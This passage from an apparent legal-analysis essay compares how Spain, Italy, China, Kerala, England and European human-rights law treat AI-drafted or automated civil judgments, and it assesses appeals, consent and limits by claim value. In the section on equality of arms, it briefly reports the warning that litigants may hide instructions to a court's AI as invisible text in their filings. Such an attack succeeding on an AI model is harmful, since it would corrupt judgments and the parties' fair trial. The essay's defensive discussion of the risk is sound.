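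Spanish judges were uneasy about the assisted acts. *Spanish Judges Speak Out About the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the international lawyers' association UIA, reports that chief judges at a national conference objected that the decree lacked a strict framework for control, supervision and transparency. Senior judges at another meeting warned that "whoever controls the algorithm" would influence the decision, and that AI would not solve their excessive workload. The AI Act should eventually provide much of the framework the chief judges wanted, but Spanish courts can use such drafts without it until December 2027.

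### Whether an automated act can use AI

The decree does not specify whether the "suitably programmed" system behind an automated act may be a machine-learning model. Julià-Pijoan (2026), in *Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas*, argues that Article 56 covers only deterministic software that follows written rules, and that AI falls under Article 57, which requires a human to validate the result.

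Part of the argument is that Article 57 refers to data and algorithms, whereas Article 56 repeats the definition from a 2007 Spanish law on electronic public services, passed long before today's AI. Developers program rule-based software in the ordinary sense but train a learned model. These points are suggestive but not decisive, because a rule-based program is also an algorithm, and Julià-Pijoan acknowledges that many lawyers treat automated decisions in Spanish administrative law as including AI.

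The requirement that every automated act be traceable and open to justification supports the argument better, since deep-learning systems usually cannot meet it. Julià-Pijoan also objects on democratic grounds that parliament sets court procedure, and a model that adjusts its own method would take over part of that work. For the same reason, he regards translating procedural law into code as a form of legislating that Spain's constitution reserves to the national parliament and government, not the regions.

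If he is right, Spanish law lets software act alone only where people can inspect its rules, and a person must decide when the software uses methods that nobody can fully inspect. But he points out that rule-based software falls outside the AI Act and the remit of Spain's AI supervisor, so the systems that act without a human have the least specific regulation. He proposes public impact assessments, a consultation before each system goes into use, regular audits and a right to human review that extends to faults in the code.

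His suggestions for automation go well beyond numbering pages. They include admitting cases of eviction for unpaid rent and divorce by mutual consent, as well as applications for payment orders, where the court checks that a debt is for money, due and supported by documents. The justice ministry is already working on automating the payment-order procedure and passengers' claims against airlines.

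The payment-order example is too optimistic for consumer debts, because checking a contract for unfair terms requires the legal interpretation that Article 56 excludes. A program could admit claims between companies and pass every consumer claim to a judge, as long as the form reliably showed whether the debtor was a consumer.

### Italy, China, Kerala and England

Italy reserves more to the judge than Spain does. When courts use AI, Article 15 of Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI for organising the courts and for administrative work. Until the AI Act fully applies, AI systems in the ordinary courts also need the ministry's authorisation.

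The Italian law's reference to facts and evidence is valuable because it covers the work a judge does before she signs. A judge who approves a draft without looking at the messages has arguably let the software assess the evidence, which the Italian law forbids and the Spanish law does not mention. But the Italian law does not define how much of the assessment she must do herself, and it sets no specific penalty for doing too little.

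China's Supreme People's Court takes a similar position in its 2022 opinion on AI in the courts. AI may not decide a case in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. Its results are only for reference, and users may decline its help or stop using it at any time. This right to refuse matters because the court system presses judges to use new technology, but it may protect them less in practice if judges who decline AI drafts fall behind colleagues who accept them.

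In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a policy for its district courts that bars them from using AI tools to decide any finding, relief, order or judgment. Judges and staff may use approved tools for limited purposes. They must check the results, including translations, and record each use. The policy is stricter than the European laws on drafting, and an appeal court could examine the records.

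Judges in England and Wales have guidance on AI rather than a statute. The October 2025 version makes them personally responsible for everything produced in their name. It accepts AI for summarising text and administrative work, but advises against using it for legal analysis or for research that they cannot verify. Judges must always read the underlying documents. They do not generally have to disclose how they prepared a judgment.

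Of all these rules, that instruction to read the documents most directly addresses the problem in the gearbox case. A judge who follows it will see the customer's request for a repair, even if the software omitted it. But the instruction is only guidance, and because judges need not disclose their methods, the parties are unlikely to find out when a judge ignores it. Kerala's record of AI use and England's instruction to read the documents would work better together than either does alone.

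The table compares the rules at four degrees of human involvement. It covers only these rules, so "no ban" does not mean a court has the power to act. The AI Act entries describe the law once the Act's duties apply.

| Rules | Judge decides with AI research or a summary | Software drafts the judgment and a human must approve it | Judgment takes effect unless a human stops it | Judgment takes effect with no human |
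|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Allowed | Allowed if the review is meaningful; SCHUFA may make the draft itself the decision | Needs a law and safeguards, unless a human is meaningfully involved | Needs a law and safeguards |
| UK Act of 2025 | Allowed | Allowed; extra safeguards if the review is not meaningful | No general ban; safeguards apply unless a human is meaningfully involved | No general ban; safeguards apply, with stricter rules for sensitive data |
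| EU AI Act | Allowed; often high-risk | Allowed; high-risk | No express ban; recital 61 opposes it | No express ban; recital 61 opposes it |
| Spain, Decree-Law 6/2023 | Allowed | Allowed if the user requests the draft and the competent official validates it | Only simple acts without legal interpretation | Only simple acts without legal interpretation |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Allowed with ministry authorisation | No express ban, but the judge must assess law, facts and evidence | Banned | Banned |
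| China, 2022 opinion | Allowed for reference | Allowed for reference | Banned | Banned |
| Kerala, 2025 policy | Limited use of approved tools, with checks and records | Banned if the AI determines findings or the result | Banned | Banned |
| England and Wales, judicial guidance | Summaries accepted; unverifiable research discouraged | No express ban, but the judge must read the documents | Not covered | Not covered |

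## What fair-trial guarantees demand of each model

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act bans automated civil judgments outright, so a European party who insists on a human judge has to rely mainly on national law or on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights developed its Article 6 case law in disputes about ministers, experts and overworked judges, so applying it to software means arguing by analogy, though some of the analogies are close.

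Many courts already need to know what fair-trial guarantees demand of the AI they use. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) surveyed its member states in October 2025, and 46% of the 33 that replied said their courts used generative AI, mostly for summaries and other editorial help. None mentioned using it to estimate the outcome of a case. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) reports the survey and advises courts on complying with Article 6.

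### Whether a machine can be a tribunal

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who headed the civil courts of England and Wales as Master of the Rolls until autumn 2026, doubts that a machine can be the independent and impartial tribunal that Article 6 guarantees. *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2025) starts from the finality of judgments. People can challenge a company's or ministry's automated decision in court, but a court's own decision is "the end of the road".

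Vos then argues that a machine can imitate independence but cannot have it, because its programming and training determine its response. He accepts that upbringing and education shape human judges too, so he puts most weight on emotion. A machine cannot feel mercy or sympathy, and he believes that people value these qualities in whoever judges them. He concludes that an AI is "probably not" an independent or impartial tribunal, but adds that he can see both sides. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, Vos (2026) repeats the doubt and proposes a fundamental right to have humans decide final outcomes, unless the parties have accepted another method in advance.

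The point about emotion does not fit the legal test for independence very well, because a judge with no sympathy for anyone can pass that test. Since *Campbell and Fell v. the United Kingdom* (1984), the Strasbourg court has looked at how a tribunal's members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure and whether the tribunal appears independent.

Human dignity may be a better basis for Vos's objection. Zou and Lefley (2025) argue in *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* that courts should interpret Article 6 in the light of dignity, which includes protection from dehumanisation. An AI judge could dehumanise people by not hearing them, or by deciding about them without human judgement or empathy. Zou and Lefley conclude that this "thicker" reading strongly suggests keeping human judges at the core of the process. But Article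 6 also protects companies, which have no human dignity. On this reading alone, the gearbox customer would have a good claim to a human judge, while an incorporated garage would have a weak one.

Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, rejects the argument that an AI judge would lack independence. Górski takes independence to mean that nobody interferes with the decision, not that the decision-maker is free of all prior influence. Legal databases, social background and prejudice "programme" human judges as well. Górski concludes that an AI judge with enough technical protection would be no less independent than a human one, and perhaps more transparent, because experts can inspect a dataset but not a judge's mind. The point about transparency applies less well to large language models, whose developers seldom publish all their training data. Górski still thinks that fairness requires a human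 in most cases, for reasons related to the examination of evidence.

A parliament could pass a law creating a machine tribunal. Vos notes that whether a tribunal is "established by law" depends on domestic rules, and he expects some parliaments to authorise machine involvement in judicial decisions. Supporters could also cite *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), in which the Strasbourg court defined a tribunal by its function of deciding matters under rules of law after a prescribed procedure, which software could conceivably do.

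The main obstacle to letting a program decide cases alone is *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), which arose after a minister departed from an expert committee's assessment of candidates for a new appeal court. The European Court of Human Rights said that a tribunal must by its nature consist of judges selected on merit, meaning technical competence and moral integrity. Tests could show that a program is competent, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish its moral integrity.

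The law would also have to adapt the criteria for independence. A fixed term protects a judge from dismissal after an unwelcome ruling. If a ministry could retrain or replace a model whenever its judgments cost the state too much, the model would be no more independent than a judge whom the government can dismiss at will. Parliament could require the court to keep the same version for a set period and publish every change to the model's instructions. That might satisfy the institutional criteria, but a machine is probably still not a tribunal under the present case law, mainly because of the requirement in the Icelandic case.

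### Drafts from a vendor or a ministry

When machine learning informs a decision, the judge remains the tribunal as long as she really decides. Judges have long relied on expert witnesses and law clerks, who are not tribunals either. Vos therefore goes too far in worrying that, if a machine cannot be a tribunal, courts may breach Article 6 every time machine learning informs a decision.

*Chevrol v. France* (2003) concerned a doctor with an Algerian diploma who wanted to practise in France under a treaty. France's highest administrative court asked the foreign ministry whether Algeria was applying the treaty, and treated the answer as binding. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the French court had given up its power to examine a decisive question for itself.

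A judge can reject an AI draft, but if she has no time to check it, she may give up that power in practice. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2024), Vos reported a French judge's warning that it is easy to get round a ban on automated decisions by having the machine "advise" a human. The French judge expected economic pressure to stop people from questioning the advice.

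Who controls the software also matters. Górski quotes Gentile, who argues that government influence over the training data or the design of a court's algorithm would raise doubts about independence. Górski replies that this is no different in principle from other improper influence. In practice, it could be much harder to detect. A minister who telephones a judge affects one case, and the judge can testify about the call. By contrast, instructing the software to treat official records as reliable unless something contradicts them would look harmless, but it could help the state in every claim against it.

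Buying the software from a company reduces the ministry's influence but creates other conflicts of interest. The company may also sell to debt collectors, or be a party to a case itself. In *Sara Lind Eggertsdóttir v. Iceland* (2007), Iceland's Supreme Court had relied on a medical board's opinion in a negligence claim against a hospital, although several doctors involved in the opinion worked there. The Strasbourg court found a violation. Deputat compares this to AI that helps a court assess evidence, because the software has a role similar to an expert's even if the law does not call it an expert.

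CEPEJ recommends that AI output never bind judges, and that judges be free to refuse it and never have to justify departing from it. It also recommends that the judiciary control the technology and data, be able to audit them, and be free to change supplier. These are good rules, but the guidelines apply them inconsistently. One paragraph allows infrastructure to be controlled by "governmental entities", which could include the justice ministry. Under another, procedural law should determine when the system runs, so that judges need not activate it. If a draft appears automatically in every file, the right to refuse AI suggestions may come too late for a judge who has already read the draft. Spain's rule protects judges better because it requires the user to request the draft.

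### Showing the parties what the software wrote

In *Krčmář and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2000), the Strasbourg court found a violation of the right to adversarial proceedings because the Czech Constitutional Court had collected documents itself and used them in a property dispute without showing them to the claimants. The Strasbourg court had gone further in *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), which concerned a lower court's comments on an appeal, holding that the parties themselves may judge whether a document calls for a reply, even if it contains nothing new. A court therefore cannot justify withholding an AI summary just by saying that it only repeats the file.

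Deputat concludes that judges should tell the parties when they use AI, show them the reports they take into account and give them time to comment. She acknowledges that this is difficult because procedural codes do not treat AI analysis as evidence and the software is not a participant in the case. CEPEJ similarly gives parties a right to know which elements of a decision AI has assisted and recommends equal access to the AI's outputs.

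A serious argument against disclosing AI drafts to the parties is that they are part of the court's internal work. In *Marc-Antoine v. France* (2013), the Strasbourg court accepted this reasoning for a reporting judge's draft decision, which a French court had kept from the parties. However, the reporting judge belonged to the tribunal, unlike the software. The comparison works best when the judge has already decided and uses AI to put her decision into words. A draft that gives her the result before she has read the evidence is more like a submission from an outsider.

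Disclosure is most clearly necessary when the output adds something to the file, such as the 80% estimate of what caused the gearbox failure. The duty is less certain for a summary, but a court can easily send one to both sides, and users of the AI Arbitrator already check its summaries. Even disclosing drafts can be practical. Many California courts publish tentative rulings before a hearing, where the parties argue about them. Disclosing drafts takes extra time, since a party who sees an unfavourable draft will usually find something to dispute.

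An automated system has no private deliberations to protect, so the court has even less reason to keep the system's provisional decision secret. The court could send the decision to both parties and invite replies before it takes effect. However, the same system would then assess objections to its own work. A separate model could assess them instead and might make different mistakes, but a party who thinks software has misunderstood him may want a person to read his reply.

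### Unequal knowledge of the court's software

*Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993) is the leading case on equality of arms in civil trials. A company and its bank disagreed about an oral agreement between one representative of each. The bank's manager could testify about the conversation, but the company's former director could not, because Dutch law treated him as a party. The Strasbourg court held that this put the company at a substantial disadvantage.

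AI assistance can create a similar imbalance if only one side has the means to find errors in the court's analysis. Deputat suggests giving parties access to a state-approved AI system, state-funded expert opinions and enough time to respond. Consumer AI already reduces part of the problem. Vos observes that people without a lawyer now turn first to ChatGPT or Copilot. The customer can use a chatbot to help write a defence, but he cannot learn from it how the court's own system handled his messages.

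Automated decisions would give an advantage to parties who sue often. A debt buyer with 10,000 claims could learn which descriptions the system accepts, while each debtor has only one attempt. CEPEJ also warns that parties may hide instructions to the AI in their documents, for example as invisible text. A court can remove hidden text before the software reads a file, but frequent claimants would still have more experience with the system. Letting everyone test documents on it in advance would spread that experience more evenly, though it would also make the system easier to manipulate.

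### Evidence and witnesses

Article 6 leaves the rules of evidence mainly to national law, but the court must properly examine what the parties submit. The leading case, *Kraska v. Switzerland* (1993), offers little encouragement to a party who suspects that a judge read only an AI summary. A Swiss judge had said during public deliberations that he had not had time to read all the papers. The Strasbourg court confirmed the duty of proper examination but found no violation, because nothing showed that the Swiss court had failed to examine the appeal properly. Other parties would usually have even less evidence, since few judges would admit this and most deliberate in private.

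The text of a judgment can sometimes show that the proceedings were unfair. In *Carmel Saliba v. Malta* (2016), as summarised by legalblog.ie, the European Court of Human Rights found it unacceptable that a civil court had ruled against a man without convincing reasons, relying on conflicting evidence and disregarding his counter-arguments. A polished AI draft is less likely to reveal such a failure because it can present conflicting evidence as a consistent account.

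According to Górski, proper examination is the requirement that AI judges fail to meet, for three reasons. AI cannot keep up with changing social attitudes, such as how much exaggeration people accept in public criticism. It cannot reliably weigh varied evidence and the connections between its parts. It also cannot perform the judiciary's role of checking the other branches of government. He makes an exception for simple cases, such as undisputed invoices.

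Górski's argument about evidence depends on what AI could do in 2023, as he makes clear by repeatedly referring to its current state. Models have improved greatly since then, so a court should now test how well they weigh evidence rather than assume they can't. His other two reasons are more durable, but they matter more in a dispute about free speech than in one about a gearbox.

Psychologists have found that people detect lies only slightly better than chance, which weakens the common claim that a judge must see a witness to know whether he is lying. Losing the judge's questions may therefore matter more than losing the witness's facial expressions. A judge who notices a gap in the garage owner's account can ask about it at once, whereas an AI summary of his statement may remove the gap. Software can also ask questions, but a court would have to show that it asks the right ones. CEPEJ advises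 against replacing the judge's assessment of evidence and would begin pilots with payment orders and small claims in which all the evidence is documentary.

### The hearing and public scrutiny

Courts can decide a civil case without a hearing if the dispute does not depend on a witness's credibility or on contested facts that need oral evidence. But in *Pönkä v. Estonia* (2016), the Strasbourg court found a violation after an Estonian court decided a small claim in writing without explaining why, although the defendant had asked for a hearing. An automated system that never offered hearings would repeat that mistake whenever a party had a good reason to want one.

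With an assisted decision, the timing of the draft matters more. A hearing gives each party a chance to change the judge's mind, which is harder if she arrives with a finished judgment for the other side. The court could allow its software to produce a draft only after the hearing. This would have little downside, because the draft could then include what the parties said.

Hearings are public so that people can scrutinise the judiciary. If a court reads out only the result, it matters whether the public can see the reasons in some other way, as legalblog.ie's *Civil Decision [ECHR]* explains with reference to *Ryakib Biryukov v. Russia* (2008). Observers can see whether a judge listens, but with software they see only the inputs and outputs, and Vos expects its methods to become harder to check. A court could compensate by publishing the software's decisions and error rates and letting researchers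 test it with altered versions of old cases. For small claims, whose hearings seldom attract an audience, this might reveal more than an open courtroom does.

Automation would clearly help courts meet another guarantee, a decision within a reasonable time. But Stuff's opinion article *Why AI shouldn't decide simple court cases* (2026) objects that sending "simple" cases to machines would create a two-tier system in which only people before a human judge exercise their Article 6 rights. The objection is too broad if it means that small claims must follow the same procedure as large ones, since the Strasbourg court accepts simpler procedures for small claims. It is stronger when it concerns the tribunal itself, because a small claim may justify a shorter hearing, or none, but not a less independent tribunal.

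### Whether a judge can adopt a machine's reasons

A court must answer arguments that could decide the case. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a tenant argued that his landlord had sued too late, and the appeal court ordered his eviction without addressing the point. The Strasbourg court found a violation without deciding whether the argument was right. It remains strict about failure to give reasons, and in December 2025 it found a violation in *Gondert* because a court of last instance had not explained why it refused to refer a question to the EU Court of Justice. The judgment was not yet final when ACA-Europe's *Flash News CEDH No 8 25* (2025) reported it.

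Language models make this part of the duty easy because they can produce an answer to every argument in a list. AI drafts might therefore reduce the number of judgments that fail by leaving an argument unanswered. It is less clear whether those answers are the judge's reasons.

Case law on borrowed text suggests that they can be. In *Helle v. Finland* (1997), the Strasbourg court accepted that a court may adopt a lower body's reasons if it has addressed the essential issues rather than merely endorsing the earlier decision. In *Crinion v. IG Markets* (2013), an English judge had taken about 94% of the words of his judgment from the winning barrister's written argument. The Court of Appeal strongly criticised this but upheld the judgment because it was satisfied that the judge had considered the losing side's case.

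A judge can therefore make AI-drafted reasons her own by examining the issues and agreeing with the answers. The English case also shows why disclosure matters. The losing side had seen the barrister's argument, so it could compare it with the judgment and challenge the copying, but a party who never sees the AI draft cannot make that comparison.

Deputat would require judges to check the facts and law in AI-generated text, rewrite generic passages and mark which parts the software wrote. Marking the text helps, but it is better evidence of who wrote a passage than of how carefully the judge considered it. A judge could rewrite every sentence of a draft without questioning its result, or adopt a paragraph unchanged after studying the evidence for an hour. It might be more useful to require her to explain briefly, in her own words, which finding decided the case and which document supports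 it. She could still copy the explanation from the draft, but she would have to do so deliberately.

When a system decides a case without a judge, no judge can adopt its reasons, so the stated reasons must be the ones that produced the decision. Rule-based software can easily provide these, but a language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. CEPEJ says that courts should use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. Taken literally, that would exclude the large language models that CEPEJ's guidelines are mainly about.

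### The €1,900 repair claim under each guarantee

The table assumes that the customer has filed a defence, that the software has missed his message asking for a repair, and that the assisted decision starts from a full AI draft.

| Guarantee | Assisted decision | Automated decision | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal established by law | Met, if the judge really decides | Needs a statute, and probably fails even with one | A human judge for disputed claims |
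| Independence | Doubtful if a ministry or vendor can steer the drafts | Depends on who can change the model | Court control and a public record of changes |
| Impartiality | Doubtful if the vendor has ties to the garage | The same doubt, with no judge to correct a bias | A declaration of the vendor's interests; tests with the parties' names changed |
| Adversarial procedure | The customer cannot correct a summary he has not seen | He cannot correct the software's findings before judgment | Both sides see the summary or provisional decision and can reply |
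| Equality of arms | A garage with a lawyer can challenge the software's analysis more easily | A garage that sues often learns which wording works | Help for the customer; removal of hidden text |
| Examination of evidence | Fails if the judge does not look at the message, but he may be unable to prove it | Fails because nobody considers the message | The judge reads the original messages |
| Public hearing | Available, but less useful if the draft comes first | Papers may be enough, unless the garage denies receiving the message | A hearing on request, with no draft until afterwards |
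| Reasoned judgment | Must address his argument that he asked for a repair | Must address it too, with reasons that match the actual decision | A finding on the message with a link to it |
| Reasonable time | Some improvement | Probably a large improvement | Time limits for any added human review |

Most of the safeguards in the table work for both models, and several need no new technology. The first row is the exception, because better summaries and clearer reasons would make an automated judgment fairer but would not make the software a tribunal.

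### A right to human involvement

Deputat proposes a new procedural right to human involvement that combines four rights she finds in data protection law: to be informed, to receive an explanation, to obtain human intervention and to appeal. Parties could use it throughout a case, and judges would have matching duties. Because the right would belong to the parties in civil proceedings, it could protect companies as well as individuals, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR.

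Under Article 6, adversarial procedure already supports a right to see AI material that may influence the judgment, and the duty to give reasons already covers much of the right to an explanation. Deputat also proposes that judges explain how the AI contributed to the assessment of evidence. This may be too demanding, since a judge can explain how she used an output but often cannot know how the software produced it.

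The basis for a right to human intervention depends on whether a machine can be a tribunal under Article 6. Deputat does not address this question; she concentrates on fair procedure and does not analyse independence and impartiality. If a machine cannot be a tribunal, Article 6 already gives the parties a right to a human judge, but if it can, that right needs a separate argument, such as one from dignity. Her objection that automated judging transfers judicial power to AI is a start on that argument, but it does not explain why a parliament could never authorise the transfer. The right to appeal would add to the protection of Article 6, which does not guarantee an appeal in civil cases.

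Deputat's most valuable addition is a proposal for low-value cases in which AI drafts the full judgment. The parties would receive a report on how the judge interacted with the system, and the software would record her changes. Someone in the position of the applicant in *Kraska* could use these records as evidence. If they showed that the judge approved the gearbox draft after 40 seconds without opening a message, the customer could argue that she had not properly examined his case. But judges might open documents just to leave a trace, and a government could use the records to monitor judges, which would threaten their independence. The court, not the ministry, would therefore have to keep the records.

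States could introduce this record through a rule of procedure, without recognising a new human right. Courts could change a rule more easily than a right as the software changed.

### The American balance of stakes, error and cost

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without "due process of law". Courts often decide how much procedure this requires by using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. The test weighs three things:

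- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Supreme Court adapted the test to private lawsuits in *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), making the third factor mainly the other party's interest. The claimant had secured a charge on a man's house before trial without notice or a hearing. The Court found the procedure unconstitutional, partly because the claim concerned an alleged assault, where it considered the risk of error higher than in disputes that documents can largely settle, such as many debt claims. That distinction would also favour automating debt claims before others.

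The test can count against human review. In the earlier illustrative model of AI drafts, a judge who caught half the mistakes reduced wrong judgments from 4% to 2.96%. If each mistake cost someone €600, her review would save an average of €6.24 per case. At €100 an hour, that would pay for less than four minutes of her time.

The Supreme Court does not reduce due process to such a calculation, and an average hides the much higher risk of error when a customer says the software ignored his message. *Mathews* sets procedures for cases in general, not for rare exceptions, but a court could treat disputed claims as a separate category and require a judge for those.

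Under this test, the argument for a human judge weakens as software becomes more accurate or judges' time becomes more expensive. Article 6's requirement of a tribunal does not depend on error rates in the same way. American due process also has a requirement of this kind, the right to an impartial decision-maker. The Supreme Court enforced it in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) against a mayor who was paid a fee only when he convicted. Software has no such stake in the result, so an American court would have to decide whether that is enough to make it impartial.

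## Appeal to a human judge, consent and limits by value

A state that wants software to decide disputed claims can let the loser appeal to a human judge, or use the software only when the parties agree to it. Vos has supported both safeguards, though with changing emphasis. Deputat would add limits on the value and complexity of the claims.

### Vos's proposals from 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, Vos told Scottish lawyers that AI might at some stage take some decisions, "at first, very minor" ones (*Speech by the Master of the Rolls to the Law Society*, Vos, 2023). He set two conditions. The parties must know whether a judge or a machine made each decision, and they must always be able to appeal to a human judge. He thought people would probably never accept a machine's decision about a child's welfare, but might come to trust one on a commercial or compensation claim sooner than many expected.

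By October 2025 he was considering a specific use of AI, assessing damages for personal injury. In *What a difference a year makes* (Vos, 2025), he said nobody could really tell him why AI should not do this. AI would take a couple of minutes, while a claimant might wait two years for a judge. He repeated his earlier points about finality and human emotion, and added a concern that the law might stop changing because AI's decisions would reflect the state of knowledge at one moment.

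In 2026 Vos put more weight on consent. *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports that in February he asked when a person or business should be able to consent to a machine's judgment. In April, in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (Vos, 2026), he predicted that "basic economics" would lead to machines informing or directing routine decisions, at first only where the parties agreed. Two weeks later, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026), he added that people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent and after a change in legislation. He expected human judges to keep final appeals about people's basic legal rights, a narrower role than hearing appeals in every case.

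His fullest statement is the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (Vos, 2026), which he gave in Sydney in August. It extends the list of candidates to damages for medical negligence and share valuations in shareholder disputes. It also leaves open whether the law should retain a final appeal to a human judge in every case. Three years earlier, he had made that appeal one of his two conditions.

Consent cannot simply replace an appeal, because it protects only people who distrust the machine beforehand. A claimant who trusted the machine and agreed to use it may later find that its decision left out half her medical records, and she would then need a way to appeal.

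Vos's speeches make a forecast and a recommendation, and the forecast rests mainly on cost. The Law Gazette reports that he expects many more claims because AI lets people write them free of charge. He also expects people with minor disputes to want the faster and cheaper route. He cites eBay as evidence that people already accept machine decisions, since it handles 60 million disputes a year and resolves 90% of them without human intervention. The comparison is weak by his own reasoning, because a buyer who loses on eBay can still go to court, but a party who loses in court has nowhere else to take the dispute.

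None of this is the policy of the English courts. Vos's successor has called the judiciary's approach "cautious but positive" (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Under a position statement issued by Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge, AI may support the courts' work but not replace judicial decision-making (Scottish Legal News, *England*). Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, goes further and argues that AI should never replace humans in judging (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*).

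### The French report on compensation

Vos finds support in a report on artificial intelligence and civil justice by Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank. In Vos's translation, the report recommends that the use of algorithmic systems, including AI, "should also be considered in compensation litigation", for example over personal injury.

The recommendation is more modest than the proposal Vos uses it to support. The sentence he quotes does not specify who decides the award, so it would cover both a calculator that shows the judge a range of past awards and a program that makes the award itself.

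Vos also credits the report with the point that assessing injury damages is largely mechanical once a machine has every relevant recent award. This is true of only part of the task. If a dentist breaks her wrist, past awards can give a range of damages for the pain and stiffness, but they cannot show whether she will be able to practise again or whether an old injury had already weakened the joint. Medical experts often disagree about such things. In the American car accident case, a judge had already established the facts and valued the injury before GPT-5 achieved its perfect score. A safer version of the proposal would have a judge settle the disputed facts, or the parties agree on them, before the software calculates the damages.

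Some of Vos's candidates can also involve large sums. A minority shareholder's stake may be worth millions, yet in the same lecture he expects people to accept machines for "small disputes at first instance". He seems to be using two tests, how mechanical the decision is and how much money depends on it, and they can conflict.

### What a party gets from each design

"An appeal to a human judge" can mean anything from a new trial to a quick look at the software's reasons. The table sets out the main choices, which a legislature could combine in many ways.

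| Choice | What the party gets | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full rehearing | A judge decides the case afresh from the evidence | The court, which pays for two decisions, and the winner, who has to prove the case again |
| Limited review | A judge looks for a serious mistake in the machine's decision | The appellant, who has to find the mistake and demonstrate it |
| Appeal as of right | A judge whenever the loser asks | The court, which also hears hopeless appeals, and winners, who wait longer for their money |
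| Appeal with permission | A judge only if the appeal looks strong enough | The appellant, who has to make a convincing case early, often without a lawyer |
| Opting in | A human judge unless the party agrees to the machine | The court, which needs enough judges for everyone who says nothing |
| Opting out | The machine unless the party objects in time | The party who misses or misunderstands the notice |
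| Limit by amount | A human judge above a fixed sum | People to whom a small sum matters a great deal |
| Limit by complexity | A human judge if somebody recognises the case as difficult | The court, which has to examine each case before assigning it |
| Limit by type of claim | A human judge for excluded subjects | People with an unusual case of an ordinary type |

A full rehearing as of right would help the gearbox customer most. He could simply say that he disagreed, and the garage would have to prove its bill to a judge who read all forty messages. An objection to a German payment order has much the same effect once the case reaches a trial court. An ordinary English appeal would help him much less, because he would generally need permission and would have to explain why the missing message made the judgment wrong, which requires some knowledge of the law on repairs.

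Appeal judges are reluctant to disturb a trial judge's findings of fact partly because the trial judge saw and heard the witnesses. This reason for limited review does not apply to a program that decided on documents, since the appeal judge can read the same documents.

Human rights law also favours a full rehearing. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), which concerned a professional disciplinary body, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a body which does not itself satisfy Article 6 may decide first, as long as a court with full jurisdiction can then examine the case. The Court was stricter about ordinary courts in *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), a criminal case, where it held that the first-instance court must itself be impartial, even if an appeal is available. A government would therefore have a stronger legal position if it set up the software as a preliminary step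 outside the court than if it called the software's output a court judgment.

The limit by amount is the easiest of the three to apply, because the claim form already states the sum. But a claimant can stay below it by reducing the claim slightly or dividing it in two. A limit by complexity fits the purpose better, but a difficult case can look simple, as the gearbox claim does until someone reads the message asking for a repair. Software that screens for complexity may miss such a case for the same reason that it would decide the case wrongly.

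### Deputat's rules for small and large claims

In Deputat's scheme, a judge approves the AI draft before it binds anyone, and the parties have further rights before and after. These rights would be at least as useful to people in a system with no judge at the first stage.

For low-value or simple disputes, she has in mind procedures like Scotland's for claims below £5,000 and the European Small Claims Procedure for claims below €5,000. The judge or either party could propose that AI draft the judgment. The court would then issue an order explaining what the AI would do and giving the parties time to object. An objection from either party would be final and would keep AI out of the case. A party could also object in part, for example by accepting AI for the timetable and the disclosure of documents but not for deciding who wins.

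Deputat's main safeguard against abusive appeals is that nobody could appeal merely because the court had used AI, or because it had not. Without this rule, a party could stay silent about the software and complain about it only after losing. The loser could still argue that the judgment was wrong, and only a human judge could hear that appeal. But the rule should be worded to allow an appeal if the judge approved the draft without looking at the evidence, because the customer's complaint is then about the judge's failure to decide. Deputat prohibits rubber-stamping, and that prohibition would achieve little if nobody could appeal against a breach of it.

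High-value or complex disputes would go through a risk check first. A judge would consider the amount, the sensitivity of the subject, the difficulty of the legal reasoning and how unusual the dispute is. If the case passed, what happened next would depend on how much of the work the AI did:

- **AI drafts the whole judgment.** Both parties must request this. They gain an extra appeal to another judge of the same first-instance court, limited to serious breaches of substantive law or procedure in the AI-assisted process. The extra appeal covers the final decision but not matters such as the timetable.
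- **AI assists and the judge does more of the work.** A party or the judge may propose this, but both parties must agree. They receive the AI's version of the decision and can comment on it before the judge gives judgment. They get no extra appeal.

Parties could always choose a traditional process, though normally only once at each court level, so that nobody could use the choice to cause delay. Deputat would also allow an appeal against an order refusing AI. This is odd in a scheme meant to prevent abuse, since it gives parties another way to delay the case.

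The scheme asks for the clearest consent from the parties most likely to have lawyers. Two companies with a large contract dispute must both request an AI draft, while a customer with a small bill apparently accepts one by failing to object before the deadline. Deputat's reason is that speed matters more in small claims and the risk is lower. But most defendants in debt cases never respond, so their silence is poor evidence of consent. Requiring express consent would protect them better but would produce far fewer AI drafts.

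### Whether courts still need three levels

Civil courts in Europe generally have three levels: a court of first instance, an appeal court, and a supreme court or court of cassation. Deputat concludes that AI does not make it necessary to change this structure for now. First-instance courts would use AI the most. An appeal court could use it only to assist, with both parties' consent and on matters that hardly affect the outcome. The highest court would remain a "court of humans", because its rulings guide all the others.

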